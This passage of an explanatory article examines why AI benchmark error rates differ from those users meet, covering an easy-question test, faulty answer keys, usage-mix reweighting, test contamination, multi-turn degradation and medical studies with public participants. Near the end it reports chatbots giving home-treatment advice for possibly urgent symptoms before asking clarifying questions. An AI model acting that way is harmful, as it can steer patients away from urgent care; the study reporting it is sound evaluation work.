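In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test of easy questions that models still fail at high rates. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) argues that most benchmarks measure a model's ceiling, the hardest things it can do, and overlook its floor, the simple things it can do every time. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

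The test covers 20 basic skills with 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of a seed prompt and three variants. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. The researchers ran each prompt six times on each model, without web search, code or a system prompt (standing instructions from a developer).

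Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and scored them in several ways. The simplest score is the share of single attempts that are right. The lenient family score credits a model that succeeds in at least one of several attempts. The strict family score credits a model only if it answers all four prompts in a family correctly in all four attempts, so one wrong answer out of 16 fails the whole family. The table gives the results for the five best models.

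| | Top five models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single attempt | 96% to 98% |
| Families passed, lenient score | 100% |
| Families passed, strict score | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best. Faisal reports that it was right on 97.8% of single attempts and passed 92.4% of families under the strict score. Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%. The weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%. With only 136 families, a strict score of about 92% has a margin of error of roughly 4 or 5 points either way, so small differences between the leaders don't mean much.

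The same answers give Astra an error rate of 2.2% when each answer is scored separately and 7.6% when a family of 16 counts as wrong if it contains any error. The second figure would be higher if the errors were spread evenly. If each answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, Astra would get all 16 right in only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It did so in 92.4%, so its errors must cluster in a few hard families. In the formula above, this means p is close to zero for most of these questions and quite high for a few.

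For a person who asks one simple question, the single-attempt rate is the relevant one. For software that repeats the same kind of task many times, the strict score is more informative because it shows how many kinds of task the model can handle without supervision. For work that consists of many different steps, Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model that is right 96% to 98% of the time can still fail most tasks. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the result, the model will fail more than half of 17-step tasks at 96% accuracy per step, and more than half of 35-step tasks at 98%.

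Most of the errors involved images. Of the 544 prompts, 316 (58%) include a picture and 228 are text only, but mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. The error rate on prompts with images was therefore at least about 1.9 times the rate on text alone. Rojas reports that 31% of wrong answers misjudged a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% miscounted objects. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. If the test had contained fewer pictures, all the models would probably have scored higher.

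People find the questions easy but don't get them all right either. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed prompt correctly, and that the raters' average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%. That is lower than the accuracy of the top five models. If the variants are as hard as the seeds, the average rater would get all 16 answers right in at most 90.8% of families, and so would not beat Astra under the strict score. The test is good evidence that models fail at some simple tasks, but it doesn't show that people are more reliable at them.

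Humanity's First Exam also selected its questions for difficulty. Kelly and colleagues began with widely shared posts on X and Reddit in which users showed new models making elementary mistakes. They used elementary reasoning exams and public lists of failures to expand these into a pilot set of 500 prompts, which they sorted into 23 narrow skills. A skill that models had never failed at in public was therefore unlikely to become a category.

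The researchers then wrote new seed prompts for each skill and ran each prompt four times on each of five models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. To qualify, a prompt had to produce at least one error in those 20 attempts. It also had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd. This process produced 321 seed prompts in May and June 2026, and the final test uses 136 of them.

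Requiring one error in 20 attempts is much less strict than the requirement for Humanity's Last Exam. On the invented pool, a rule like this raises the error rate about threefold, while requiring five failures in a row raises it twentyfold. The effect on Astra is probably smaller, because Astra was not on the panel and the requirement applied only to the seeds. Still, the top models' 2% to 4% error rate probably overstates how often they would fail at equally simple tasks chosen at random.

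Future editions may be harder. Google is running a contest until December 15, 2026, with $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, and Rojas expects winning entries to shape later editions. Scores could then fall between editions even if the models were no less reliable.

### Why filtering collects answer-key errors

A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because the official answer is wrong. A filter that selects the questions models fail keeps both kinds. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and this will happen more consistently with better models. Questions with wrong official answers are therefore more likely to pass the filter than almost any question with a correct one.

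Suppose 1% of the questions submitted for a test have a wrong official answer, which the models never give, and the other 99% have the same mix of difficulties as the invented pool. If the builder keeps only the questions on which a model's first attempt is marked wrong, 19% of the test will have wrong official answers. If five attempts in a row must be marked wrong, that share rises to 46%. A model that answered every question in the stricter test correctly would score only 54%.

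Human review after filtering can remove these questions, but checking an expert-level answer takes time. Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. They acknowledged this limitation and planned a period of public feedback after the release. According to Scale AI, that feedback and the removal of questions that a web search could answer reduced the set to 2,500 questions. The version that the team published in Nature in January 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, also has 2,500.

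In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the official answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The online encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* adds that the exam's team partly replicated the finding and said it hoped to start revising the exam continuously. If the estimate is right, a model that answered all of those questions correctly would score about 70% on them.

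Artificial Analysis based its ranking on the May 2025 revision, which predates FutureHouse's audit, so some of the 44.5% of Claude Fable 5's answers that were marked wrong may have been correct. The audit can't show how many, because it covered only two subjects and the answer keys in other fields may be better or worse.

Answer-key errors are also common in tests where filtering is probably not the main cause, such as text-to-SQL benchmarks. These ask models to write database queries and usually compare the results with those of an official query. *SALUS* reports an automated estimate of 37% for the BIRD benchmark, as well as a manual check of 200 random BIRD tasks that found 68 wrong official answers, or 34%. The paper attributes such errors to complex subject matter and tired annotators.

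The share of tasks found to have errors depends heavily on how auditors look for them. Earlier audits of BIRD's development set, which researchers use while building their systems, found errors in 6.9% to 50.1% of the tasks examined. Another audit found errors in 52.8% of a smaller version of BIRD and in 62.8% of Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer benchmark. Correcting the answers moved some systems as many as nine places in the rankings.

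The BIRD team has acknowledged the problem. In November 2025 it released a corrected development set after a review led by five doctoral students and industry engineers, who drew on a year of user comments. The researchers who ran the automated audit checked the new release and found that 47 of the 68 errors they had found were still there.

Errors on this scale make close rankings unreliable. The best systems on BIRD are only 1 to 3 percentage points apart, but *SALUS* calculates that differences of up to about 5 points on the development set could be due to faulty answers. On that set, the audit could not reliably distinguish the top system from the next 20.

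A faulty answer key can also make a system look better than it is. Leading systems score above 80% on BIRD. If 37% of the official answers used for those scores are wrong, only 63 tasks in 100 have a correct official answer, so a system that scores 80% must match a wrong answer on at least 17 tasks. Selecting only the tasks that the system fails would discard those 17, because its answers were marked correct, and would keep the tasks where the system was right and the official answer was wrong.

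## How do test questions differ from what people ask?

Even a benchmark that kept all its easy questions could give a misleading error rate for ordinary use, because test questions and users' requests tend to cover different subjects. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published large studies of what their users ask for, which allow a rough comparison.

### What people ask chatbots for

The largest study of ChatGPT, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), covers consumer accounts from the product's launch in November 2022 to July 2025. The researchers used software to sort a representative sample of conversations, so none of them had to read the conversations. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the analysis at 1.5 million conversations. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* puts the representative sample, which runs from May 2024 to June 2025, at about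 1.1 million.

A language model classified each message into one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The table shows the three largest groups of topics, which account for nearly 80% of use, and two smaller topics that often come up in public debate.

| Kind of request | Share of messages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.3% | Tutoring, how-to advice, health and fitness, ideas |
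| Writing | 28.1% | Editing, drafting, translation |
| Seeking information | 21.3% | Facts about people and places, products, recipes |
| Computer programming | 4.2% | Writing and fixing code |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | Talking through a personal problem |

By the end of the study, more than 70% of messages to ChatGPT were unrelated to work. People asked for information or advice in about 49% of messages, asked ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task in 40%, and did neither in 11%, for example when they shared a feeling.

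The mix of requests people send to ChatGPT changes quickly. Information-seeking rose from 14% to 24% of use in a year, while writing fell from 36% to 24%, according to the United Nations University's summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If 8% of answers to information requests and 1% of writing responses contained an error, moving ten percentage points of use from writing to information would raise the overall error rate by 0.7 percentage points.

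The same three groups still led in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that requests to make, analyse or find images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages. People were more than twice as likely at work as outside it to ask ChatGPT to produce something.

People use Anthropic's Claude quite differently. For the January edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, its consumer product, and a million exchanges from its API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. Both samples cover one week in November 2025. Claude then matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation.

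Computing and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 34% of the Claude.ai conversations and 46% of the API exchanges. Help with coursework and teaching came second on Claude.ai, at 15%. Anthropic and OpenAI sort messages differently, so their shares aren't strictly comparable, but that alone could hardly explain the difference between Anthropic's 34% and OpenAI's 4%.

For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work made up only about a sixth, but this count excludes Claude Code, Anthropic's product for programmers.

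OpenAI's figures have similar gaps. *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers messages up to September 2026, excludes business accounts and the coding product Codex, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. The data also leave out users who give an age under 18 and people who have opted out of having their data used for training, according to OpenAI's description of the Signals project (2026).

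### What benchmarks ask

Many leading benchmarks, such as GPQA Diamond, test academic knowledge, and about 40% of Humanity's Last Exam is mathematics. Neither test measures much of what a model needs to plan a week of meals for a user.

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience, which test knowledge of specific facts, come closest to matching the information-seeking messages that make up about a fifth of ChatGPT messages. The match is loose, because information-seeking also includes recipes and product searches. Coding benchmarks apply to about 4% of ChatGPT's consumer messages but perhaps a third of Claude.ai conversations, so the same test can be a good guide to one product and nearly irrelevant to another.

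*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) directly compared test questions with real users' questions on a single subject, sorting both by topic, by what the person wanted and by the form of the answer. The benchmarks concentrated on climate science and looking up facts. Users more often wanted broader knowledge that they could apply, with a structured explanation.

The climate questions people asked chatbots were also very similar to those they asked each other on Reddit. That suggests the difference comes from what people want to know rather than how they write to chatbots. The study also found that the topics of the latest full report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change closely match those of real questions, so a test builder without access to usage logs could use the report to guide the mix of topics.

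### Requests without a single right answer

Most benchmarks need an official answer to each question, but many real requests have none. Two people could edit the same cover letter quite differently and both do it well. The same is true of party ideas, advice about a difficult colleague and much other practical guidance. A grader can still check these responses for false statements, but a factual error rate doesn't count responses that are accurate but dull, badly organized or useless to the person who asked.

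Responses that make no factual claims also lower the response-level error rate. Suppose 4.8% of all responses contain a major factual error, and a third of responses make no factual claims. All the errors are then in the other two-thirds, where the rate is 7.2%. Someone who mainly looks things up would meet errors more often than the overall rate, and someone who mainly polishes their own prose would meet them less often.

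The model can make clear errors on some writing requests. More than half of the writing requests in the ChatGPT study ask the model to edit, critique or translate text. Because the user supplies the text, the model has little need to recall facts, but it can still change the meaning. A test of factual recall would not measure how often it does so.

### How reweighting works

If a test has the wrong mix of questions, its error rate can still be useful after reweighting, which means recomputing the rate so that each kind of question counts as often as it occurs in real use. The tester sorts the test questions and a sample of real requests into the same groups, measures the model's error rate on the test questions in each group, and then averages those rates, giving each group a weight equal to its share of real use. In symbols,

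E = Σ u(g) × e(g)

where e(g) is the model's error rate on the test questions in group g, and u(g) is the share of real requests that belong to that group.

The table applies this to a hypothetical model that is wrong on 1% of easy questions, 10% of medium ones and 60% of hard ones.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix in the test | 10% | 30% | 60% | 39.1% |
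| Mix in real use | 85% | 12% | 3% | 3.9% |
| Real use with twice as many hard requests | 82% | 12% | 6% | 5.6% |

For real use, the sum is 0.85 × 1% + 0.12 × 10% + 0.03 × 60% = 3.85%.

Hard requests are 3% of use in this example but account for 47% of the errors. Each percentage point of use that moves from easy to hard requests adds 0.59 points to the overall error rate. A reweighted error rate therefore depends heavily on the share of hard requests, which is small and difficult to measure.

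The easy questions cause a different problem. A test designed to rank models has few of them, so it gives an imprecise estimate of the error rate on easy requests. If the test in the example has 1,000 questions, only 100 are easy, and an error rate of 1% means the model got one of them wrong. One error in 100 is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5.4%. Since easy requests make up 85% of use, the reweighted rate could be from about 3.0% to 7.6%, even if the other two rates were known exactly.

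A test meant to estimate the error rate in use would need a very different mix of easy, medium and hard questions. The standard statistical rule is to set the number of questions in each group in proportion to the group's share of use multiplied by how much results vary within it. For a test of 1,000 questions, that means about 625 easy, 265 medium and 110 hard. This mix would roughly halve the margin of error without adding questions, but the test would be much worse at telling good models apart.

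The same arithmetic gives a rough correction for Humanity's First Exam, where pictures accompany 58% of the prompts and visual mistakes caused 73% of the wrong answers. If E is the overall error rate, the rate on prompts with pictures is at least 0.73E / 0.58, or about 1.26E, and the rate on text alone is at most 0.27E / 0.42, or about 0.64E. Suppose that 7.8% of real requests involve a picture, which is the share OpenAI classes as multimedia. The reweighted error rate would then be at most

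0.078 × 1.26E + 0.922 × 0.64E ≈ 0.69E

or about 30% below the published one. The 7.8% is only a stand-in, since it includes requests to create images, and a photograph of a homework problem may count as tutoring instead.

Anthropic uses a similar calculation to estimate how much of a working day Claude could handle. It multiplies Claude's success rate on each task by the task's share of a worker's time and adds up the results. Only two of data entry workers' nine tasks appear in Claude's usage records, but one of them, entering data from source documents, takes up most of their day and has a high success rate. Data entry therefore gets one of the highest scores of any occupation. Microbiologists score lower than you would expect from their task list, because Claude covers half their tasks but not the laboratory work that takes the most time.

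### When reweighting fails

Reweighting can't supply an error rate for a kind of request the test leaves out. Suppose 10% of real requests are of a kind missing from the test, and the reweighted error rate for the other 90% is 3.85%. The overall error rate could then be anywhere from 3.5%, if the model never fails on the missing kind, to 13.5%, if it always does. Anthropic's estimate for occupations has the same problem. Tasks that never appear in its records add nothing to the total, which amounts to assuming Claude would fail at all of them.

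It is hard for a test to include every kind of task because people use AI models for so many. Anthropic found more than 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai, and the ten most common made up only 24% of conversations. To cover them all, a test with a few dozen categories would have to group many tasks into each one.

Reweighting can also fail when tasks are combined into groups, because the questions within a group may differ between the test and real use. If a test's health questions are mostly difficult diagnoses, but people mostly ask about vitamins and sore knees, giving the health group its correct share of use will still overstate the error rate. Choosing test questions for their difficulty causes this problem in every group it affects. Narrower groups reduce the problem, but each has fewer questions, so its error rate is less certain. In the example with 1,000 questions, splitting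 the 100 easy ones into ten topics would leave ten in each, far too few to measure an error rate of 1%.

Finally, the tester may not know how common each kind of question is in real use. Most published usage studies sort messages by topic, but the error rate often depends more on difficulty. Anthropic's reports come closer to measuring difficulty, since they estimate how long each task would take a person and how many years of education a reader would need to understand the request. Both are only rough measures of difficulty for a model, because a long but repetitive job may be easy for it.

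The software that sorts real requests also makes mistakes, and even a few can distort the results when a group is rare. If it wrongly labelled 2% of the easy requests in the example as hard, the hard group's share would rise from 3% to 4.7%. The reweighted error rate would then be 4.9%, a quarter more than the true 3.9%.

Even a test that matches the mix of questions people ask goes out of date, because that mix changes. Anthropic's June report shows that personal use of Claude rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On April 14, 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. If a model handles tax questions badly, a sample from May would miss most of the errors that users met in April.

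### Tests built from real requests

Test builders can avoid some of these problems by starting with real requests. WildBench, published by Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues in 2024, contains 1,024 tasks chosen from more than a million logged conversations with chatbots. Since many of the tasks have no official answer, a language model grades each response using a checklist written for that task. WildBench ranked the leading models of the time in almost the same order as Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the responses of two models and vote for the better one. But its builders chose challenging tasks, so a WildBench score is a poor estimate of how a model does on ordinary requests.

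Outside researchers usually have to build such tests from public collections of chats, because developers keep their own logs private. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) points out that these collections skew toward casual use. A test drawn from them would probably underrepresent professional work, where tasks tend to be longer and harder. The error rate it measures would therefore tend to be lower than the one people meet when they use the model in their jobs.

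A set of real prompts can also include too few examples of important subjects. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) examined prompts from Chatbot Arena with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate concepts. Step-by-step mathematics and numbered instructions were among the best-covered concepts, while discussions of factual accuracy and requests that the assistant should refuse were among the worst-covered. Low coverage may mean that people rarely raise these subjects. If so, a test that copies the real mix would need a very large number of prompts to measure how well a model handles them, which is one reason developers also keep separate tests for rare but serious failures.

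Tests of practical work can give higher error rates than academic ones. *TRUEBench* (2025) tests models as productivity assistants on requests with realistic constraints. OpenAI's o1 scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and 76.8% on GPQA Diamond, but 67.3% on TRUEBench, so its error rate was about three times as high on TRUEBench as on MMLU-Pro. None of the 31 models tested reached 70% on TRUEBench.

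The models' ranking changed much less than their scores. On its own, one academic benchmark accounts for 83% of the variation in TRUEBench scores between models, and the other accounts for 73%. Either would be a fair guide to which of two very different models is the better assistant, but a poor guide to how often that assistant fails. The remaining variation is large enough for models with similar academic scores to swap ranks.

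A response can break one of several constraints and still save someone time, and a user who notices can ask for a correction, which a single-response test doesn't allow. So a low score on TRUEBench doesn't mean that users find a third of o1's responses useless.

### How users choose and divide their tasks

Benchmark builders assign the same tasks to every model, but users decide what to ask a chatbot. They tend to repeat requests that worked and drop ones that failed, so the mix of requests depends partly on the model's error rates. They can also split a hard job into steps and check each one.

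Splitting a job into steps can make the model much more likely to complete it. Suppose a job has four steps, and the model has an 80% chance of getting each one right. If it attempts the whole job at once, it succeeds about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If the user checks each step and asks for a second attempt whenever one fails, the chance of getting a step right rises to 96% and the chance of completing the job to about 85%. The 85% figure assumes that the user notices every error and that the second attempt is independent of the first, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

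In the June report, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, where people delegate more, the median session that produced one had a single human prompt.

Anthropic estimated success in real use by having Claude judge whether it had completed each task in a sample from November 2025. The company checked these judgments against a researcher's ratings of a small set of conversations, and describes the measure as accurate in direction but not exact. By this measure, Claude succeeded in 67% of Claude.ai conversations and 49% of API exchanges. Part of the difference may arise because each API record is a single request and response, which gives the user no chance to correct the model.

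Success varied with the kind of work. Claude judged that it had succeeded in 78% of conversations about managing personal life and 61% of those about software development. Success varied less with the level of education needed to understand the request. On Claude.ai, the success rate was 70% for requests that needed less than a high school education and 66% for college-level ones.

Anthropic also compared success with task length, meaning the time a person would need to do the task alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress mainly by the longest task, in human working time, that a model completes at least half the time. The table shows Anthropic's comparison.

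| | Task length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|
| METR's software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 hours |
| METR's software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| API exchanges | 3.5 hours |
| Claude.ai conversations | about 19 hours |

Both sets of usage data come from just before the release of Opus 4.5, so Sonnet 4.5 is the fairer comparison. In the API data, the success rate fell from about 60% for tasks under an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more. On Claude.ai it fell much more slowly, and the 19-hour figure comes from extending a straight line. Anthropic suggests that conversation helps because it breaks a complex task into smaller steps and lets users correct the model along the way.

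The 19-hour estimate is weak for other reasons too. Claude estimated how long each task would take a person, whereas METR times people on its tasks. Random mistakes in Claude's estimates would make success appear to fall more slowly with task length than it does, and so increase the estimated length at which success reaches 50%. Claude also judged its own success, and it may have missed errors that users found after the conversation ended.

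The most serious objection, which Anthropic itself raises, is that people may avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail at. The success rate in Anthropic's records would then overstate how well Claude would do on all the tasks people might have brought. Suppose an office has 100 tasks, and a model has a 90% chance of success on half of them and a 10% chance on the rest. If the staff bring it all 50 of the promising tasks and only five of the others, they will see it succeed about 83% of the time, whereas it would succeed 50% of the time on all 100.

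A better model could even look worse. If a new version has a 50% chance of success on the difficult tasks, the staff may start bringing it all 100. The success rate they see would then fall from 83% to 70%, even though the new model is at least as good at everything. Anthropic warns that its own data may not show improvement between models for this reason.

Two findings fit this account, though neither proves it. Success rates tend to be lower in countries where people write more sophisticated requests, and Anthropic suggests that more educated populations may attempt harder tasks. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the March edition of the Economic Index found that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even after adjusting for task type, model and country. The longer-term users may have learned what to ask for and how to ask,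 or people who met many failures may have given up before six months had passed.

People use AI models for a wider range of tasks as they gain experience. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many distinct kinds of task as in their first four weeks. This count is cumulative, so it could not fall, and it doesn't show how many of the new tasks people repeated.

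The work scientists bring to Claude also differs from their work as a whole. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7% of them, compared with an estimated 27.6% of researchers' working time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Scientists in an accompanying survey considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results than analyzing it. They may bring data analysis to Claude because Claude does it well, or because much of their other work happens in a laboratory.

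Usage records contain little evidence about tasks that people avoid. Reweighting by usage doesn't help, because these tasks get a weight close to zero however often the model would fail at them. That weight is correct for estimating the errors people meet today, but not for deciding whether to give the model a new kind of work. To find out how often the model would fail at such work, a tester has to assign it the tasks, as METR does for software.

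## Why can a model do worse in use than on a test?

A model can do worse in use than on a test, even though choosing difficult questions and leaving out web search usually make a benchmark's error rate higher than the rate users meet. The test's questions may have been in the model's training data. Many benchmarks also provide everything the model needs in one message, allow it to reason for a long time, and count any answer that passes an automatic check as correct.

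### Memorized test questions

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, including copies of many benchmarks. A model that has seen a question with its answer may repeat the answer without being able to solve a similar problem. Leaked questions lower the chance of error on the test and leave the chance of error on users' questions as it was. If a model has memorized a share m of the answers, spread evenly over easy and hard questions, and would otherwise be wrong at a rate e, its measured error rate is

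(1 − m) × e

A model that gets 20% of new questions wrong would get only 14% of a test wrong if it had memorized 30% of the answers.

One way to detect memorization is to write new questions that closely match the old ones. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. They had people write about 1,200 new problems without help from language models, and checked that these were about as hard for people as the originals. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, by as much as 8 percentage points, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of the original problems tended to drop more, as they would if they had memorized those problems. But the relationship was loose (r² = 0.36), so memorization was probably not the only cause.

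The leading models may have seen the original problems too, but remembering the answers would barely raise the score of a model that can already solve grade-school arithmetic. On harder tests, memorization could still raise a strong model's score.

SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software, and both the bugs and the official fixes are public. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, partly because the leading models it tested could reproduce official fixes or other details of some tasks. This shows that the models had seen material from the test, but measuring how much that raised their scores would require a matched set of new tasks. It is therefore unclear whether stronger models have narrowed the gap between test and use, or whether the same gap now appears on harder benchmarks.

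### Incomplete requests

A benchmark question normally contains everything the model needs to answer it, but people often start with a vague request and add details later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters by splitting each of 600 tasks from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, the first message asked only how long it would be before Jay was ready for a snowball fight. Later messages gave the number of snowballs he could make in an hour, the number he wanted and how fast they melted.

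Another language model played the user and revealed at most one detail per message. The model under test was not told that more details were coming. Each conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the simulated user ran out of details, so the model could have several chances to answer correctly.

The researchers tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and ran each task ten times in each condition. When the models received the task piece by piece, their scores were on average 39% lower than when they received the original task in one message. When they received all the pieces at once as a list, their scores were only about 5% lower, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The table shows GPT-4.1's error rates on the four kinds of task where an answer is either right or wrong.

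| | Original task in one message | All pieces in one message | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 3.4% | 11.3% | 27.4% |
| Database queries | 7.0% | 13.5% | 54.0% |
| Commands to other software | 5.3% | 1.5% | 37.1% |
| Arithmetic problems | 8.3% | 10.3% | 29.3% |

GPT-4.1's score on database queries fell by about half, but its error rate rose nearly eightfold, because it had made so few errors to begin with.

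The models often tried to give a complete answer too early, guessed the missing details, and kept relying on those guesses even after the user supplied the real information. Extra reasoning didn't prevent this. The performance of the two reasoning models in the experiment, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell about as much as that of the others, and their longer responses allowed for more assumptions.

Most of the loss was in consistency. Laban and colleagues compared a model's best and worst runs on the same task, using the 90th and 10th percentiles of its scores. The best runs scored 16% lower, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points. A user who gets a bad answer after a long exchange may therefore do better by starting a new conversation with all the details in the first message.

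Repeating the details at the end of a conversation helps less than giving them all at the start. When the simulated user restated everything in a final message, GPT-4o's average score on four kinds of task rose from 59.1 to 76.6. It scored 90.9 when it got the same details at the start. The model had the same information in both cases, so the earlier conversation must have caused the remaining loss.

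The simulated user held back facts the model needed for its first answer, then supplied the next fact without correcting any mistakes. These results therefore don't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's suggestion that conversation helps Claude with long tasks.

The 39% is not an estimate of how much worse models do in ordinary use. Few people reveal exactly one fact per message, and a real user can point out that an answer is wrong. But the simulated user always supplied every necessary detail in the end, and real users may not. Laban and colleagues think their result probably understates the loss in real conversations with incomplete requests. In their smaller experiment with 31 tasks, splitting a task into just two pieces made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini much less reliable.

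Newer models have narrowed the gap only slightly. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a 33% drop in accuracy. Models improved most in Python programming, where some lost only 10% to 20%.

Training aimed at the problem may achieve more. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model to wait when details are missing, then answer as it would have if the request had been complete. The paper concludes from consistent results on five models that such training can largely close the gap. However, its main tests used only about 100 tasks of each kind, and a model that learns to handle tasks split into pieces may still struggle with real users' less orderly requests.

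The size of the drop also depends on which score the result is compared with. *SCB* (2026) ran a similar experiment on systems that listen and speak. All four commercial systems did worse when they heard the details one at a time than when they heard the same pieces together. But GPT-4o Realtime did better with one detail at a time (76.6% right) than with the original wording (70.0%), though not as well as with the pieces together (81.6%). Gemini 2.5 Flash's voice version did better than GPT-4o Realtime on the original wording (85.0%) but much worse with one detail at a time (55.0%).

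Models also tend to score lower on follow-up questions. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of agents, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 74.7% of opening requests and 68.6% of second follow-ups.

Neither result isolates the effect of conversation, because the later questions differ from the earlier ones and may be harder. The grader in *ToolTurns* also lacked the evidence agents had gathered for earlier requests, so it may have marked some correct answers as unsupported.

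Users can also include false information in a request. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of nearly 11,000 medical questions on which models' average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0% when the question contained a plausible falsehood. Like missing details, false information changes the question, and a test without any in its questions would not reveal the problem.

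### People working with a model

When a person uses a model to reach a decision, the result also depends on what the person tells the model and how they use its response. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford measured this in a randomized experiment with 1,298 members of the public, which they published in Nature Medicine in February 2026.

The researchers wrote scenarios about ten medical conditions, each with symptoms and a medical history. They asked participants to decide what was probably wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or treating the problem at home. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used their usual sources, mostly search engines. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table combines the rates from Sivanathan and colleagues and Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump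 AI chatbots*.

| | Models given the full scenario | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right action | 56% | 44% |

The error rate for identifying the condition was about 5% for the models alone and more than 65% for people using them. The first rate measures the models' responses, and the second measures people's final answers. The control group's error rate was below 60%, so people identified the condition more often with a search engine than with a chatbot. The two groups were about equally good at choosing what to do.

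A model can do worse in use partly because users leave out details it needs. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a New York Times report, attributes about half of the mistakes in a study to participants who gave too little information or left out the most relevant symptoms. One person told a chatbot about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but not where they were or how often they came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, although the missing details would have pointed to gallstones.

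Small differences in wording also changed the models' advice. Two participants had the same scenario, which described a potentially fatal type of bleeding around the brain. One told GPT-4o that the worst headache of their life had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o advised them to go to an emergency room. The other described a terrible headache without saying it was sudden, and GPT-4o suggested rest in a dark room.

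Even when a model named the right condition, the participant often didn't include it in the final answer. Losses at each stage multiply. If a model named the right condition in 70% of conversations, and people accepted it in half of those, they would be right only 35% of the time. (These two percentages are invented.)

The experiment is good evidence that a model's medical knowledge may not reach the person who needs it, but it can't measure the error rate for real patients. Participants asked about made-up illnesses, and people may describe their own symptoms differently. The models date from 2024, and OpenAI told the newspaper that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question.

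Some newer models still give advice before they have enough information. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026. They wrote four cases that each opened with a vague message, such as a complaint of a sore leg, and ran each case once on each model. In 9 of the 12 runs, the model gave advice about home treatment before the patient had answered any question. In 8, the model's first response included at least three questions whose answers could change how urgent the case was, so the model did both in at least 5 runs.

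The order of information in a response matters if a patient reads the first few lines and closes the chat. In one case, a patient who was vomiting suspected food poisoning and only later mentioned having diabetes and skipping insulin. That combination can be life-threatening. None of the three models asked about long-term illness or regular medicines in its first response.

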